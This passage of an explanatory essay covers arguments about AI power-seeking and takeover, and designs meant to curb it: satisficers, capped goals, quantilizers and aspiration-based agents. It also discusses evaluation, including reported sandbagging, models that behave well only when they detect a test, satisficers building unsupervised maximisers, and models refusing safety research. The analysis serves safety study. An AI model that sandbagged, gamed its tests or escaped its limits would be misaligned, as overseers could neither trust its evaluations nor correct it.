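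He also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and always predict which one a random agent is more likely to choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In the first position, the agent can eliminate any one of them, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. In the second, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each. An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and one at 0 prefers the first position, where its expected utility is 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 prefers the second, where its expected utility is 1/2 instead of 1/3. So we can't say which position a random agent is more likely to choose until we know whether most agents are satisfied by many outcomes or only a few.

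This matters less if an AI has a good chance of absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome it likes. No position could be better for an agent that maximises expected utility, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to predict more about an AI that could realistically take over the world than about one surrounded by strong rivals, for which seeking power would be risky and would mean giving up other things it values. Even an AI that could take over might decline to if it were already likely to get most of what it wanted, or if taking power required great sacrifices.

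More power for an AI also does not always mean less for people. In Tarsney's example, some friends are ordering a pizza. They all like mushrooms and peppers, but each would give way if anybody asked for something else, so each has absolute power over the toppings. People fight over power when they want different things and will not give way.

Gallow and Tarsney differ less than their conclusions suggest. Both find that an agent with random goals leans towards having more options, and neither claims to know that real AI systems will have such goals. Gallow assumes they will for the sake of argument, and Tarsney allows that future AI systems might predictably have values that make them averse to seeking power. Tarsney adds that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent AI would seek power is far too high for anyone worried about catastrophe.

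The evidence about actual training is mixed. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Its goal was wrong but not random, since keys had been useful in training. He doubts that language models would make mistakes like this on a catastrophic scale. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer sooner, it refused and gave sound moral reasons. This refusal is evidence that the model understood what was wrong with the plan, but weaker evidence about what the model would do if it were running the research.

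### Bensinger's argument about plans

An argument about plans can avoid the question of what an AI's goals are by starting from a task that people want done. Rob Bensinger gives one in an essay of 2023, MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*. His example of a task is to invent fast-running whole-brain emulation, a computer simulation of a human brain. He imagines drawing a plan at random from everything that anyone could write down, with weights that depend on length. All we know about the plan is that it would succeed. Bensinger claims that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone, for three reasons:

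- The task is so hard that a plan which succeeds usually involves gaining enough knowledge and technology to do many other dangerous things.
- A plan is more likely to succeed if it includes gathering resources and removing threats.
- People are made of useful material and depend on food, water and air that a plan could use for something else. They are also a threat, because they could build a rival AI.

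This claim is about plans, and Bensinger connects it to AI with a premise about selection. He expects current methods to produce AI systems that are, in the ways that matter, more like randomly drawn plans than like the plans of a civilisation of brilliant humans. Training is a search for whatever performs well, and he sees no reason for it to reproduce the complicated machinery in human brains that makes people's plans comparatively safe. If both the claim and the premise are true, an AI that could accomplish such a task would probably kill everyone in the process.

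Bensinger doesn't think that imitation avoids the problem, because an AI does not have to think like a person to predict people, just as a forecaster does not have to be a cloud to predict clouds. If a system trained on human writing became able to emulate brains, he would expect it to be an alien process that happened to be good at imitation. Turner's case for imitation assumes that the system does only the sort of things people do. The two therefore disagree about what such a system would do when given a task that no human has accomplished.

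### Turner's reply and the alignment tax

Turner objects to the idea that the danger lies in the task itself. Whether "most" successful plans are dangerous depends on how we weight them, and Bensinger's choice of weights is already an assumption about how an AI selects plans.

A small example shows how much the weights can matter. Suppose only ten plans would get a railway tunnel dug by spring, and nine of them would bring down the houses above it. Each of those nine is 12 pages long, and the harmless plan is 8. If we draw one of the ten with equal probability, the chance of harm is 90 per cent. If each extra page halves a plan's weight, the harmless plan has 16 times the weight of each harmful one, and the chance of harm falls to 9/25, or 36 per cent. If the harmless plan were 16 pages long instead, the chance under the same weighting would be over 99 per cent. An engineer who refuses to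 destroy houses would choose the harmless plan in every case.

Turner uses the term "alignment tax" for the success an AI gives up by keeping to safe plans, in order to separate what depends on the world from what depends on the AI. If the best plan overall has a 90 per cent chance of digging the tunnel in time, and the best safe plan has a 70 per cent chance, the tax is 20 percentage points. The geology and the available machines determine the size of the tax, while the AI's rule for selecting plans determines whether it accepts this loss.

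If no safe plan could succeed, the AI would have to choose between failing and doing harm, and the danger would come from the task. If safe plans worked just as well as dangerous ones, any harm would come from how the AI chose its plan. Between these extremes, both the task and the way the AI chooses matter. At the chemical plant, the AI could keep the river clean only by giving up 20 tonnes a day, which an AI that refused to poison rivers would do and an optimiser would not.

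Turner doesn't claim that powerful AI will be safe. He allows that someone might defend a weaker claim, that AI systems trained hard for success will select dangerous plans by default, largely because so many successful plans are dangerous. But this claim is about training, so it needs evidence about training. Bensinger's essay states such a premise separately, so Turner's objection counts more against the statement that the danger is "in the task itself" than against the argument as a whole.

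A commenter on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* suggests that training is more like a random draw from the simple networks that perform well than from all networks that perform well, but is unsure how much this matters to the argument. Favouring simplicity would make harmless plans more likely if they come from simpler networks, but less likely if they require complicated human-like machinery.

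### Random moves and random endings in Pac-Man

The video game Pac-Man shows how two reasonable ways of choosing "at random" can lead to opposite predictions. The player steers a character through a maze while ghosts try to catch it. Most sequences of moves lead to an early death, so a player who moves at random soon loses the character to a ghost. But if the player picks one of the game's possible endings at random and steers towards it competently, the character will probably have to survive the first level, because most endings come later.

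Suppose a simplified maze has ten junctions in a row, each with two turnings, one of which leads to a ghost that kills the player. There are 90 endings beyond the last junction, so with the ten possible deaths there are 100 in total. A player who turns at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting past the last junction, while one who picks one of the 100 endings at random and knows how to reach it has a 90 per cent chance.

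Turner uses the game to answer the objection that an AI acting at random would seize power if most plans led to it. Random moves rarely lead to power because gaining it takes a particular series of steps, and a random player will almost certainly miss one. The danger comes from a system that can aim at outcomes and reach them. Anyone who claims that "most plans" are dangerous should therefore specify whether they are counting sequences of moves or outcomes. Bensinger avoids part of this ambiguity by counting only plans that succeed, but there may still be many such plans, and they need to be weighted.

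### When counting is a good explanation

One reader of Turner's reply defended the use of counts with an example from physics. Two containers of gas are connected by an opening with a sliding door. Closing the door will not trap more than 55 per cent of the molecules on one side, because only a minute share of the possible arrangements are that uneven. With 10,000 molecules, fewer than one arrangement in 10^22 has more than 55 per cent on the left, and a real container holds far more molecules. In principle, a device could track the molecules and move the door fast enough to let them through in only one direction, but the count is still a good first explanation of why an attempt to trap more than 55 per cent on one side will fail.

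The reader argued that, in the same way, pointing out that an AI could in principle favour safe plans is not enough. If nearly every program that leads to a brain emulation also kills everyone, that could be a good first explanation of why a real AI would kill everyone. The reader took no firm position on whether the two cases are alike. Turner answered that the danger would still depend on how people generate the programs, and suggested that they might agree on this.

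Sometimes a count explains almost nothing. Nearly every string of a hundred letters is gibberish, but newspapers print very little gibberish, because journalists don't choose letters at random. Counting works for the gas because collisions between molecules make all the arrangements about equally likely, and nothing about an ordinary door favours the uneven ones. What matters is how strongly the process that selects a result favours the rare kind, compared with how rare it is. For successful plans, we can write this as

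odds of harm = (harmful plans ÷ harmless plans) × (average weight of a harmful plan ÷ average weight of a harmless one).

If harmful plans outnumber harmless ones by 1,000 to 1, an AI that gives every plan the same weight will choose a harmful plan 1,000 times as often as a harmless one. To make the odds even, it would have to give the average harmless plan 1,000 times the weight of the average harmful one. If it refused to consider harmful plans, and the refusal worked every time, it would give them no weight and never choose one.

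To decide between Turner and the reader, we would need to know both ratios. A tester could give AI systems trained in different ways simulated tasks with known safe and dangerous solutions, and vary the share that are dangerous. If all the systems did harm about as often as a random successful plan would, their choices would resemble the gas. If systems with the same options differed widely, the count would be a poor guide to any one of them. The tester should also make the tasks harder, because a selection rule that finds a safe plan when there are many may fail when there is only one. For a task like emulating a brain, nobody can list the successful plans, so even the first ratio is a matter of judgement.

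## Satisficers, capped goals and quantilizers

Satisficers, agents with capped goals and quantilizers all stop short of the highest score, but none of these designs removes harmful policies from the agent's options. If the owners of the chemical plant replace their optimiser with a satisficer, the plant can still poison the river in the same two ways, but the probability that it will changes.

Whether such an AI would use a harmful policy depends on how it chooses among the policies that are good enough. A man who could walk to work may still drive, so people are wrong to assume that the AI will not use a harmful policy just because it does not need one to reach its target. The same man may walk on most days, so it is also a mistake to conclude that the AI is as dangerous as an optimiser just because harmful policies would reach the target too.

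### A satisficer at the chemical plant

Suppose the plant's satisficer accepts any policy with an expected output of at least 80 tonnes a day and picks one of these at random, with equal probability. Seven of the ten policies qualify, and two of those are harmful, so the chance of harm is 2/7, or about 29 per cent. The satisficer may therefore poison the river even though five harmless policies would meet its threshold. The optimiser would certainly poison the river if it chose from the same ten policies.

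| Threshold (tonnes a day) | Acceptable policies | Harmful ones among them | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 7 | 2 | 2/7 |
| 100 | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| 102 | 3 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 105 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 120 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Raising the threshold can reduce the chance of harm. Moving it from 100 to 102 excludes one harmless policy and one harmful one, so the chance of harm falls from 2/5 to 1/3. At 120 only policy 130 is good enough, so the satisficer does what the optimiser does. Above 130 no policy is acceptable, and the designers have to decide what the AI should do. If they tell it to get as close to the threshold as it can, it will behave like an optimiser.

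A satisficer can also be more dangerous than an optimiser. If the owners make policy 130 impossible and set the threshold at 100, the satisficer chooses among policies 100, 101, 104 and 110, so it has a 1/4 chance of poisoning the river. The optimiser would run policy 110 and leave the river clean. Someone inspecting an optimiser can ignore a harmful policy once she knows that a harmless one scores higher, but for a satisficer she has to consider every harmful policy that meets the threshold.

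The result also depends on what counts as one policy. Suppose policy 130 is to empty a waste tank at night, and the AI's software lists it as twelve policies, one for each possible starting time. With all the original policies available and a threshold of 100, the satisficer now has sixteen acceptable policies, thirteen of them harmful. The chance of harm rises from 40 per cent to 81 per cent, even though the AI cannot do anything new.

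The risk also depends on how often the AI chooses. At a threshold of 80, a satisficer that picks one policy and keeps it has a 2/7 chance of poisoning the river. If it picks again each morning, it has about a 97 per cent chance of doing so at least once in ten days. Repeated choices may therefore make a design almost as dangerous as an optimiser, even if it looks much safer for a single decision.

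### Whether a satisficer would become a maximiser

Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, gave an influential argument that satisficers are no safer than maximisers. His example is an AI that wants an expected total of nine paperclips. It is content once it is 90 per cent sure of having built ten, because 0.9 × 10 = 9. But if the AI can rewrite its own program, Armstrong argued, it has a very easy way to reach its goal, which is to turn itself into a maximiser. The argument rests on an inequality:

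E[U | the agent maximises U] ≥ E[U | the agent satisfices U].

A maximiser always makes the decision with the highest expected score, while a satisficer sometimes makes a worse one. So if staying a satisficer would reach the threshold, becoming a maximiser generally would too. Armstrong made an exception for cases in which other agents punish maximisers. He added that the AI might find it simpler to rewrite itself as a maximiser than to carry out its original strategy. He concluded that unless designers find a very good way to forbid such rewriting, we should assume that satisficers are likely to be as dangerous as maximisers.

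The inequality shows that becoming a maximiser is an acceptable policy, but not that a satisficer would choose it. Suppose we add an eleventh policy at the plant, "install an optimiser", which leads to policy 130 and so yields 130 tonnes. With a threshold of 100, six policies are now acceptable, and three of them are harmful. The chance of harm rises from 2/5 to 1/2, but harm is still far from certain. Armstrong's point about simplicity would strengthen the case only if the satisficer favoured simple policies or considered them first, which is a further assumption about its selection rule.

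A commenter on Armstrong's essay described a case in which a satisficer has to maximize. Sally wants an expected total of at least nine paperclips and is on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and she gets ten if she turns those down. Her expected total before the toss reaches nine only if she plans to turn down the offer.

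As a satisficer, Sally would accept the nine, since they meet her target. Before the toss, her expected total is (8 + 9)/2 = 8.5, which is below her target. As a maximiser, she would hold out for ten, so her expected total would be (8 + 10)/2 = 9. Her expected total can reach her target only if she becomes a maximiser before the coin lands.

Another commenter pointed out that the example depends on Sally judging each move separately. If she can choose a plan for the whole show and stick to it, she can choose "turn down the nine". She then does what a maximiser would do, without having to rewrite herself. Her target is so high that only the best plan reaches it, as with a threshold of 120 at the plant. With a target of 8.5, she could accept the nine paperclips and remain as she was.

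Other commenters asked why a satisficer already above its threshold would change. Armstrong answered that becoming a maximiser would also satisfy the AI, so it has no reason to refuse. Both points are correct, so the AI is indifferent between changing and staying as it is. One commenter suggested that a satisficer would prefer a guaranteed 20 paperclips to a 90 per cent chance of an enormous number, because the gamble might leave it with none. But both options have expected totals above the threshold of nine, so the satisficer rates them equally.

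Designers might try to break the tie by requiring the AI's expected score to stay above the threshold from then on. Armstrong objected that the AI could meet this requirement by blinding itself or switching itself off once it was satisfied. It would then receive no information that could lower its expected score.

Even a satisficer that cannot edit its own program might build a maximiser to do its work. A commenter who had written about this in 2009 worried that the maximiser could keep running unsupervised after the satisficer had met its goal. Another commenter expected a satisficer to avoid trying to take over the world, since modest demands would meet less opposition. That could be true if opposition lowers the expected score of a takeover below the satisficer's threshold, but otherwise the satisficer has no reason to prefer modest demands.

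### What a threshold leaves undecided

In 2015 Armstrong wrote instead that the real problem is that nobody has defined what satisficers will do, rather than that they "want" to become maximisers. A threshold doesn't require a satisficer to do only the minimum needed to reach its goal, though we imagine that it would.

He illustrated this with an AI that can press a button to make one paperclip, which is enough to satisfy it. It could press the button and do nothing else. It could also turn itself into a maximiser of paperclips, or of almost anything else, as long as the button still got pressed. Or it could send out a machine to turn the universe into cream cheese, then press the button. All of these policies reach the threshold, so designers who want an AI that does as little as possible have to build that in separately.

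At the plant, designers could complete a satisficer with a threshold of 100 in several ways.

| Rule for choosing among acceptable policies | Policy chosen | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected output | 100 | 0 |
| Equal chances | Any of the five | 2/5 |
| Highest expected output | 130 | 1 |

All three AI systems are satisficers with the same threshold, but their chance of causing harm ranges from 0 to 1. The rule that takes the lowest acceptable output avoids harm at a threshold of 100 only by accident, even though it looks cautious. If the owners raise the threshold to 101, the same rule picks policy 101, which poisons the river.

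Armstrong's correction therefore rules out both mistakes described above. We cannot call a satisficer safe just because a harmless policy would satisfy it, or dangerous just because a harmful one would. Armstrong made the second mistake himself in 2011, when he argued that a satisficer was as likely to be dangerous as a maximiser because it could become one.

### Two ways to cap a goal

Designers can also try to limit an AI by capping its score, so that ten paperclips count for no more than nine. Let x be the number of paperclips the AI ends up with. A cap of nine could mean either of two things:

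- Capping the expected score: min(E[x], 9).
- Capping the score in each outcome: E[min(x, 9)].

Suppose the AI's score is capped at nine paperclips. It can make nine for certain, or take a gamble with a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing 10,000 and otherwise none, for an expected total of ten. If the cap applies to the expected score, both options are worth nine and the AI has no reason to avoid the gamble. If the cap applies to each outcome, winning counts as only nine paperclips, so the gamble is worth 0.009 and the AI chooses the certain nine.

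An agent that caps its expected score is a kind of satisficer. Every policy that reaches the cap is equally good, so the agent needs a further rule to choose among them. An agent that caps the score in each outcome is still an optimiser, but it optimises the capped score. It will not gamble on a small chance of a huge score, because any score above the cap counts only as the cap. But it will try to make reaching the cap as certain as possible.

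In the plant example, this preference for certainty can cause harm. Suppose policy 110 yields 120 tonnes on half the days and 100 on the rest, while policy 130 yields 130 tonnes every day. The owners need only 110 tonnes a day, so they set the cap at 110.

| Policy | Expected output with the cap on the expectation | Expected output with the cap on each day |
|---|---|---|
| 110 (harmless) | 110 | 105 |
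| 130 (harmful) | 110 | 110 |

If the cap applies to the expectation, the two policies tie, and an AI that breaks the tie at random has a 1/2 chance of causing harm. If the cap applies to each day's output, it removes ten tonnes from policy 110's good days, and the policy still falls short of the target on the others. Policy 130 reaches the target every day, so the AI runs it for its reliability and poisons the river, even though it gains nothing from output above 110 tonnes.

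Capping the score does not remove such incentives, even when the target is tiny. An AI with the goal of making nine paperclips might score 1 for success and 0 for failure, so its expected score is its probability of success. Even if it is 99.9 per cent sure that it has made nine, it can still raise its expected score by becoming surer. Armstrong pictured such an agent obsessively counting the paperclips it already had. Counting does little damage, but other precautions, such as locking out anyone who might take a paperclip away, could do much more.

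### The likelier route and the easier route

Defenders of capped goals sometimes argue that an AI with a modest target would take the easiest route to it. If it could make one paperclip by starting a machine, they say, it would have no reason to go to the trouble of conquering the world. To test this argument, suppose such an AI has three options, described here with invented numbers.

| Option | Chance of success | Units of effort |
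|---|---|---|
| Start the machine | 99.9% | 1 |
| Start the machine and seize the factory, so that nobody can interfere | 99.99% | 1,000 |
| Seize the town's power station first, then start the machine | 95% | 5,000 |

If the AI's score depends only on success, it takes the route most likely to succeed, however much effort that requires. It seizes the factory rather than the power station, even though the factory takes a thousand times as much effort, because people would probably resist if it went for the power station and might stop it.

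The AI can do the ordinary work first and take precautions afterwards, so the argument's assumption that it must choose between ordinary work and harmful work is also wrong. The comparison is between making one paperclip and making one paperclip and then guarding it.

Designers could make the AI prefer easier routes by subtracting a small penalty for each unit of effort. In this example, seizing the factory raises the chance of success by 0.0009 and takes 999 more units of effort, so a penalty of about one millionth per unit would be enough to prevent the seizure. But if starting the machine succeeded only 60 per cent of the time, the gain from seizing the factory would be almost 0.4, and the penalty would have to be more than 400 times as large. The penalty may also have no effect if it counts only the AI's own effort, because the AI could get others to do the work, for example by paying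 guards to seize the factory.

A deadline can also help, because an AI that cares only about the next minute has little time to seize anything. This works if the AI cannot alter the clock and starts nothing in that minute that continues afterwards. A deadline also prevents the AI from doing slow work that its owners might want, such as planning next year's production.

Despite these gaps, the cap can greatly reduce what an AI would risk. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible might accept a large chance of failure to gain a whole planet's resources. The AI in the example can improve on ordinary work by at most 0.1 percentage points, so it would not try to take over the world if the attempt had even a 1 per cent chance of failing and leaving it with no paperclips. In Carlsmith's terms, the cap lowers the AI's ambition and a reliable machine raises its satisfaction. An AI could still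 find a takeover worthwhile if success were nearly certain.

### Quantilizers and their bound

Thresholds and caps do not distinguish a normal way of reaching a target from a bizarre one. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at MIRI, proposed quantilizers as a way to make that distinction without listing the bizarre policies. According to MIRI, a quantilizer starts from a distribution γ, which might weight each action by how likely a human is to perform it. This is the trusted behaviour, also called the base. The quantilizer then works in three steps:

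1. It ranks the policies by expected score, best first.
2. It goes down the ranking and adds up their base probabilities until the total reaches q.
3. It picks one of the policies it has passed, with chances in proportion to their base probabilities.

If the last policy would take the total past q, the total includes only the part of its probability needed to reach q. A quantilizer with q = 1 imitates the base. As q gets smaller, the quantilizer behaves more like an optimiser that considers only policies with nonzero probability under the base.

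The bound follows from the third step. The selected policies have a total base probability of q, and their new probabilities must add up to 1, so the quantilizer divides each one by q. Policies outside the top fraction get 0, and the one on the edge gets something in between. So for every policy,

s(π) ≤ γ(π)/q.

Adding this up over the harmful policies gives

s(H) ≤ γ(H)/q.

Here γ(H) is the chance that the trusted behaviour causes the harm. If trusted operators have a 1 in 10,000 chance of poisoning the river, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so. The same reasoning applies to the expected amount of any kind of damage. MIRI reports that Taylor proved the expected damage is at most 10 times that of the trusted behaviour for q = 0.1, and at most 100 times for q = 0.01.

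At the plant, suppose the base gives each of the ten policies a probability of 1/10. Two policies are harmful, so γ(H) = 1/5.

| q | Policies the quantilizer chooses from | Chance of harm | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All ten | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| 0.5 | 100, 101, 104, 110, 130 | 2/5 | 2/5 |
| 0.2 | 110, 130 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 130 | 1 | 2 |

With q = 0.5, both harmful policies are in the top half, so the chance of harm equals the bound. With q = 0.2, policy 101 is outside the top fifth but still counts towards the bound, so the chance of harm is lower than the bound. A bound of 1 or more is useless, since no probability can exceed 1.

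This base is also a bad one to trust, because picking the plant's policy at random would poison the river one time in five. Suppose the owners instead take the base from records of their most careful operators, who run each harmful policy on 1 day in 1,000 and divide the other days equally among the eight harmless policies. Then γ(H) is only 0.002.

| q | Chance of harm | Bound | Expected output (tonnes a day) |
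|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 81.8 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 2% | 110.2 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 20% | 112 |
| 0.001 | 100% | No limit | 130 |

With q = 0.1, the quantilizer runs policy 110 99 per cent of the time and policy 130 the rest. It produces about a third more than the operators do, but the chance of poisoning the river rises from 0.2 per cent to 1 per cent. Reducing q to 0.01 adds less than two tonnes of output and makes poisoning ten times as likely. At q = 0.001, the quantilizer always runs policy 130, as an optimiser would.

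The owners could work out the bound without knowing which policies are harmful, using only a reliable record of how often the river was poisoned when these operators ran the plant. This is a big advantage over lists of forbidden policies, which leave out whatever nobody has thought of. If the operators would never do something, a quantilizer that copies their behaviour will never do it, even if doing it would produce 1,000 tonnes a day.

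The same feature answers one objection to satisficers. MIRI explains that a satisficer may build a maximiser because that is a good way to reach its threshold. A quantilizer will rarely do so if handing over control is very unlikely under its base distribution. The maximiser's high score cannot raise the probability of building it above γ(π)/q.

Taylor also proved that quantilizers get the highest expected score of any selection rule with the same limit on costs. We can see why from the inequality for single policies. If no policy may have more than 1/q times its base probability, we get the highest expected score by giving the top-scoring policy as much probability as the limit allows, then the next, until the probabilities add up to 1, as a quantilizer does.

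### When a quantilizer is worth using

The owners need more than a bound on the chance of harm to decide whether the extra output is worth it. Suppose they would give up 1,000 tonnes of output to prevent one poisoning. The quantilizer with q = 0.1 then has an expected result of 110.2 − 10 = 100.2, compared with 81.8 − 2 = 79.8 for imitating the operators. If they would give up 5,000 tonnes, the results are 60.2 and 71.8, so imitating the operators is better.

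Carey (2019), in *When to use quantilization*, treats this choice more generally. He divides what people care about into a stated score, U, and an implicit part, I, which the designers left out. He assumes that the average loss from the implicit part is at most k when people act as in the demonstrations. If the implicit part can only be zero or negative, a quantilizer guarantees that

E[U + I] ≥ E[U] − k/q,

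where the expectations are for the quantilizer's own choices. No other selection rule has a better guarantee. An optimiser has no guarantee at all, because the action with the highest stated score might have an unlimited hidden cost. Carey adds that the same is true of an AI that maximises a mixture of the stated score and similarity to human behaviour, because such an AI also tends to settle on one action.

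The guarantee holds only if hidden effects are never good. Suppose half of what people do has a hidden benefit worth 1,000 and the other half does hidden harm of 1,000. An AI that imitates people would then have an average hidden effect of zero. But if the harmful half has slightly higher stated scores, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 will choose only from that half, and its average hidden harm will be 1,000. If the worst possible hidden loss is small, designers may do better with an optimiser than with a quantilizer.

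Carey thinks this last case is the most realistic model of an AI trained for fully general, autonomous work, because ordinary actions can have complicated effects far into the future. For narrower tasks, he lists the conditions under which a quantilizer would help. People must have put everything important into either the stated score or their demonstrations. A result somewhat better than a human's must be good enough, and the score must reward departures from imitation. The AI must not reduce the frequency of very large benefits that nobody has noticed. He leaves open whether any important task meets these conditions.

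Designers also have to obtain the base. They could train a model to predict what a person would do, but an extremely accurate model might give almost all the probability to one action, leaving the quantilizer little to choose from. A less accurate model would leave more choice, but some of the options would be the model's own mistakes, which nobody has reason to trust. Turner and Tadepalli's results on retargetable selection rules also apply to quantilizers with a uniform base, so changing such a quantilizer's goal can redirect it towards power, much as with a satisficer.

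### How repeated choices weaken the bound

MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Part of the reason is that small chances accumulate. If the plant's quantilizer, with the careful operators as its base and q = 0.1, makes a new choice every day, it has about a 63 per cent chance of poisoning the river at least once in 100 days, compared with 18 per cent for the operators.

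The bound weakens much faster when harm comes from a combination of choices, none of which is harmful by itself. Suppose an AI can open the sprinkler valve in the office building by entering a six-digit code on a keypad. The base is a person who presses digits at random, and who has a one in a million chance of opening the valve. If the AI's score goes up with each correct digit, and it quantilizes each key press separately with q = 0.1, it will always press the correct digit, because that digit has a base probability of 0.1. The valve will therefore always open after six presses.

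No single press broke the rule. The AI raised the probability of each correct digit by a factor of 10, which is what q = 0.1 allows. But the chance of the whole code rose by a factor of 10⁶. For n separate choices, the bound on the complete sequence is

s(H) ≤ γ(H)/qⁿ.

If the AI instead quantilized whole codes, treating each six-digit sequence as one policy, the limit on its chance of entering the right code would fall to 10 in a million with the same q. This is easy for six digits, but the number of possible policies grows exponentially with the number of situations an AI may meet. SatisfIA, a research project on AI designs that do not maximise, therefore considers simple quantilization over complete policies impractical in complex environments.

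LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, but developers use something similar with language models. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N responses and a second model, trained to predict what people will like, picks the best. Like a quantilizer, this method chooses from the better part of what the language model would write anyway.

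Best-of-N sampling has a similar bound, because the chosen response can be harmful only if at least one of the N responses is. If each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful, the chance of a harmful choice is at most about 1 per cent for N = 10 and 63 per cent for N = 1,000. The chance reaches these limits if the model that chooses the response always prefers harmful ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* warns that a larger N may make it easier to find responses that exploit that model's errors. The bound also depends on how often the model that writes the responses produces harmful ones, which may be more often than any careful person would.

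### Aiming for a target

Aspiration-based designs give an AI a target to meet but not exceed. In the simplest version, from SatisfIA, the AI must make the expected total of some quantity equal a given number. A satisficer, by contrast, accepts anything at or above its threshold, so it can still maximise. If the plant's owners ask for an expected output of exactly 100 tonnes, an aspiration-based AI cannot run policy 130 every time.

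It can still run policy 130 some of the time. The SatisfIA project points out that an AI could reach any possible target by choosing at random between the policies with the highest and lowest expected totals. At the plant, it could run policy 130 with probability 2/3 and policy 40 with probability 1/3. The expected output would be exactly 100, but the chance of poisoning the river would be 2/3, compared with 2/5 for the satisficer with a threshold of 100. SatisfIA gives the example of an AI that has to restore the Earth's average temperature and randomly causes either an ice age or a runaway greenhouse effect.

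To avoid this, the project's algorithm looks for less extreme actions. At each step it finds one action that would leave the expected total at or below the target and another that would leave it at or above the target. It then chooses between them randomly, with probabilities that make the expected total equal the target. After each action it adjusts the target for the rest of the task.

In the project's shopping example, an agent can walk to a market and be sure of arriving in time, or take public transport and risk a 1/3 chance of arriving too late. At the market it can buy one or two packs of three apples, and its target is an average of three apples. If it walks, it buys one pack. If it takes public transport and arrives in time, it needs an average of 4.5 apples to make up for the 1/3 chance of getting none (2/3 × 4.5 = 3), so it buys one pack or two with equal probability.

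*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to several quantities at once. For example, an agent might have to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most €1 each. The algorithm never combines these requirements into one score. The paper proves that the algorithm will meet them on average if that is possible and the agent's model of the world is correct. The proof covers tasks with a finite number of situations, none of which the agent can return to.

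The guarantee holds only on average, and an agent that buys no fruit half the time and twenty pieces the other half still averages ten. The proof also covers only the quantities in the instruction. If the plant's owners require an average of zero waste in the river as well as 100 tonnes of output, a policy that meets both requirements cannot poison the river with waste, because waste is never negative. But the owners have to think of that harm in advance, and if they mention only output, the guarantee does not protect the river.

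To avoid harms that nobody has mentioned, the designs rely on a further choice among the policies that meet the target. Usually only one or a few policies maximise a score, but a great many may reach an intermediate target. Dima and colleagues propose using this freedom to select more cautious behaviour. SatisfIA suggests general criteria such as how much the agent changes its surroundings, how unusual its behaviour is, and how much power it has to alter the world drastically.

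Such criteria can help, but they do not identify harm directly. Suppose the plant's AI must reach its target with as little switching between policies as possible. With a target of 100, it always runs policy 100 and the river stays clean. If the target is raised to 101, it always runs policy 101 and poisons the river, even though mixing policies 100 and 104 could have achieved the same average harmlessly. A criterion that penalised changes to the surroundings might have distinguished the harmless mixture from policy 101, if the AI's model of the world included the river.

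The SatisfIA project also assumes that programmers write the decision algorithm themselves and keep it separate from the model of the world, so that they can prove things about the algorithm. This excludes systems in which one large neural network both predicts the world and chooses actions. If developers instead trained a language model to aim for 100 tonnes, the proofs would not apply, and the developers would have to test the model to find out how it chooses.

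## Testing present AI systems for what they can do and what they would do

We could work out s(H) for the satisficer and the quantilizer from their designs, but nobody wrote out a language model's selection rule, so testers have to run the model and watch what it does. A good test of what a model can do is usually a bad test of what it would do, so testers also have to decide which of the two they are measuring.

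Suppose a tester is examining the AI that pays the school's bills. To find out whether it could steal, she builds a copy of the payment system and tells the AI to move $5,000 to an outside account without the accountant noticing. She switches off any filter that gets in the way, gives the AI plenty of computing time, rewrites her instructions when they don't work, and lets it try fifty times, because a single success is enough to show that it could.

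To find out whether the AI would steal, she gives it a month of ordinary bills in the same copied system, with the school's usual instructions and filters, and an unguarded account it could empty. She doesn't mention stealing. This time she has to count every run, because she wants to know how often it takes the money.

| | Capability test | Propensity test |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Produce the harmful result | Do ordinary work, with a harmful option open |
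| Filters | Off, as far as possible | As in real use |
| Help | Tools, hints, long running times, many attempts | What a real user would provide |
| Result | The best attempt | The share of runs with a harmful choice, in each context |

### What a negative result shows

If the AI fails all fifty attempts to steal, it might still have succeeded with more time, a better tool or clearer instructions. Testers' efforts to bring out the most a model can do are called *elicitation*. When elicitation is weak, a failure may be due to the test rather than the model. If the AI instead refuses all fifty times, the tester has learned something about its choices but not whether it is able to steal.

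An AI could also fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, could underperform on evaluations without being detected when researchers told it to evade monitoring. Because the researchers asked for this behaviour, they showed that Astra can sandbag, not that it does so unprompted. But anyone who concludes from a low score that Astra lacks an ability also needs a reason to think it was trying.

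Suppose in the second test the AI pays fifty months of bills and never touches the unguarded account. This is evidence that s(H | c) is low in months like these, but only if the AI could have taken the money. If it never worked out how, the school can't infer anything about its honesty from the record. A propensity test therefore needs a harmful option that the AI is able to use, and a separate capability test can confirm that the AI is able to use it.

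The AI may also have noticed that it was in a test. The copied system might contain a supplier called "Test Vendor 3", or a year of invoices that all carry the same date. An AI that behaves well only when it thinks somebody is checking would then pass. Conversely, an AI that thinks the accountant and the money are fictional might steal in a test but never steal from a real school. To correct for these errors, the tester would have to know whether the AI recognised the test and how that changed its behaviour.

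Refusals are a problem for propensity tests too. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, studied whether four models would sabotage safety research in a simulated AI laboratory. According to Nexairi Mentis, a secondary summary, AISI found no confirmed sabotage, but two models frequently refused to do the research. Because a model cannot sabotage work it refuses to do, those runs are weak evidence of what it would do if it accepted.

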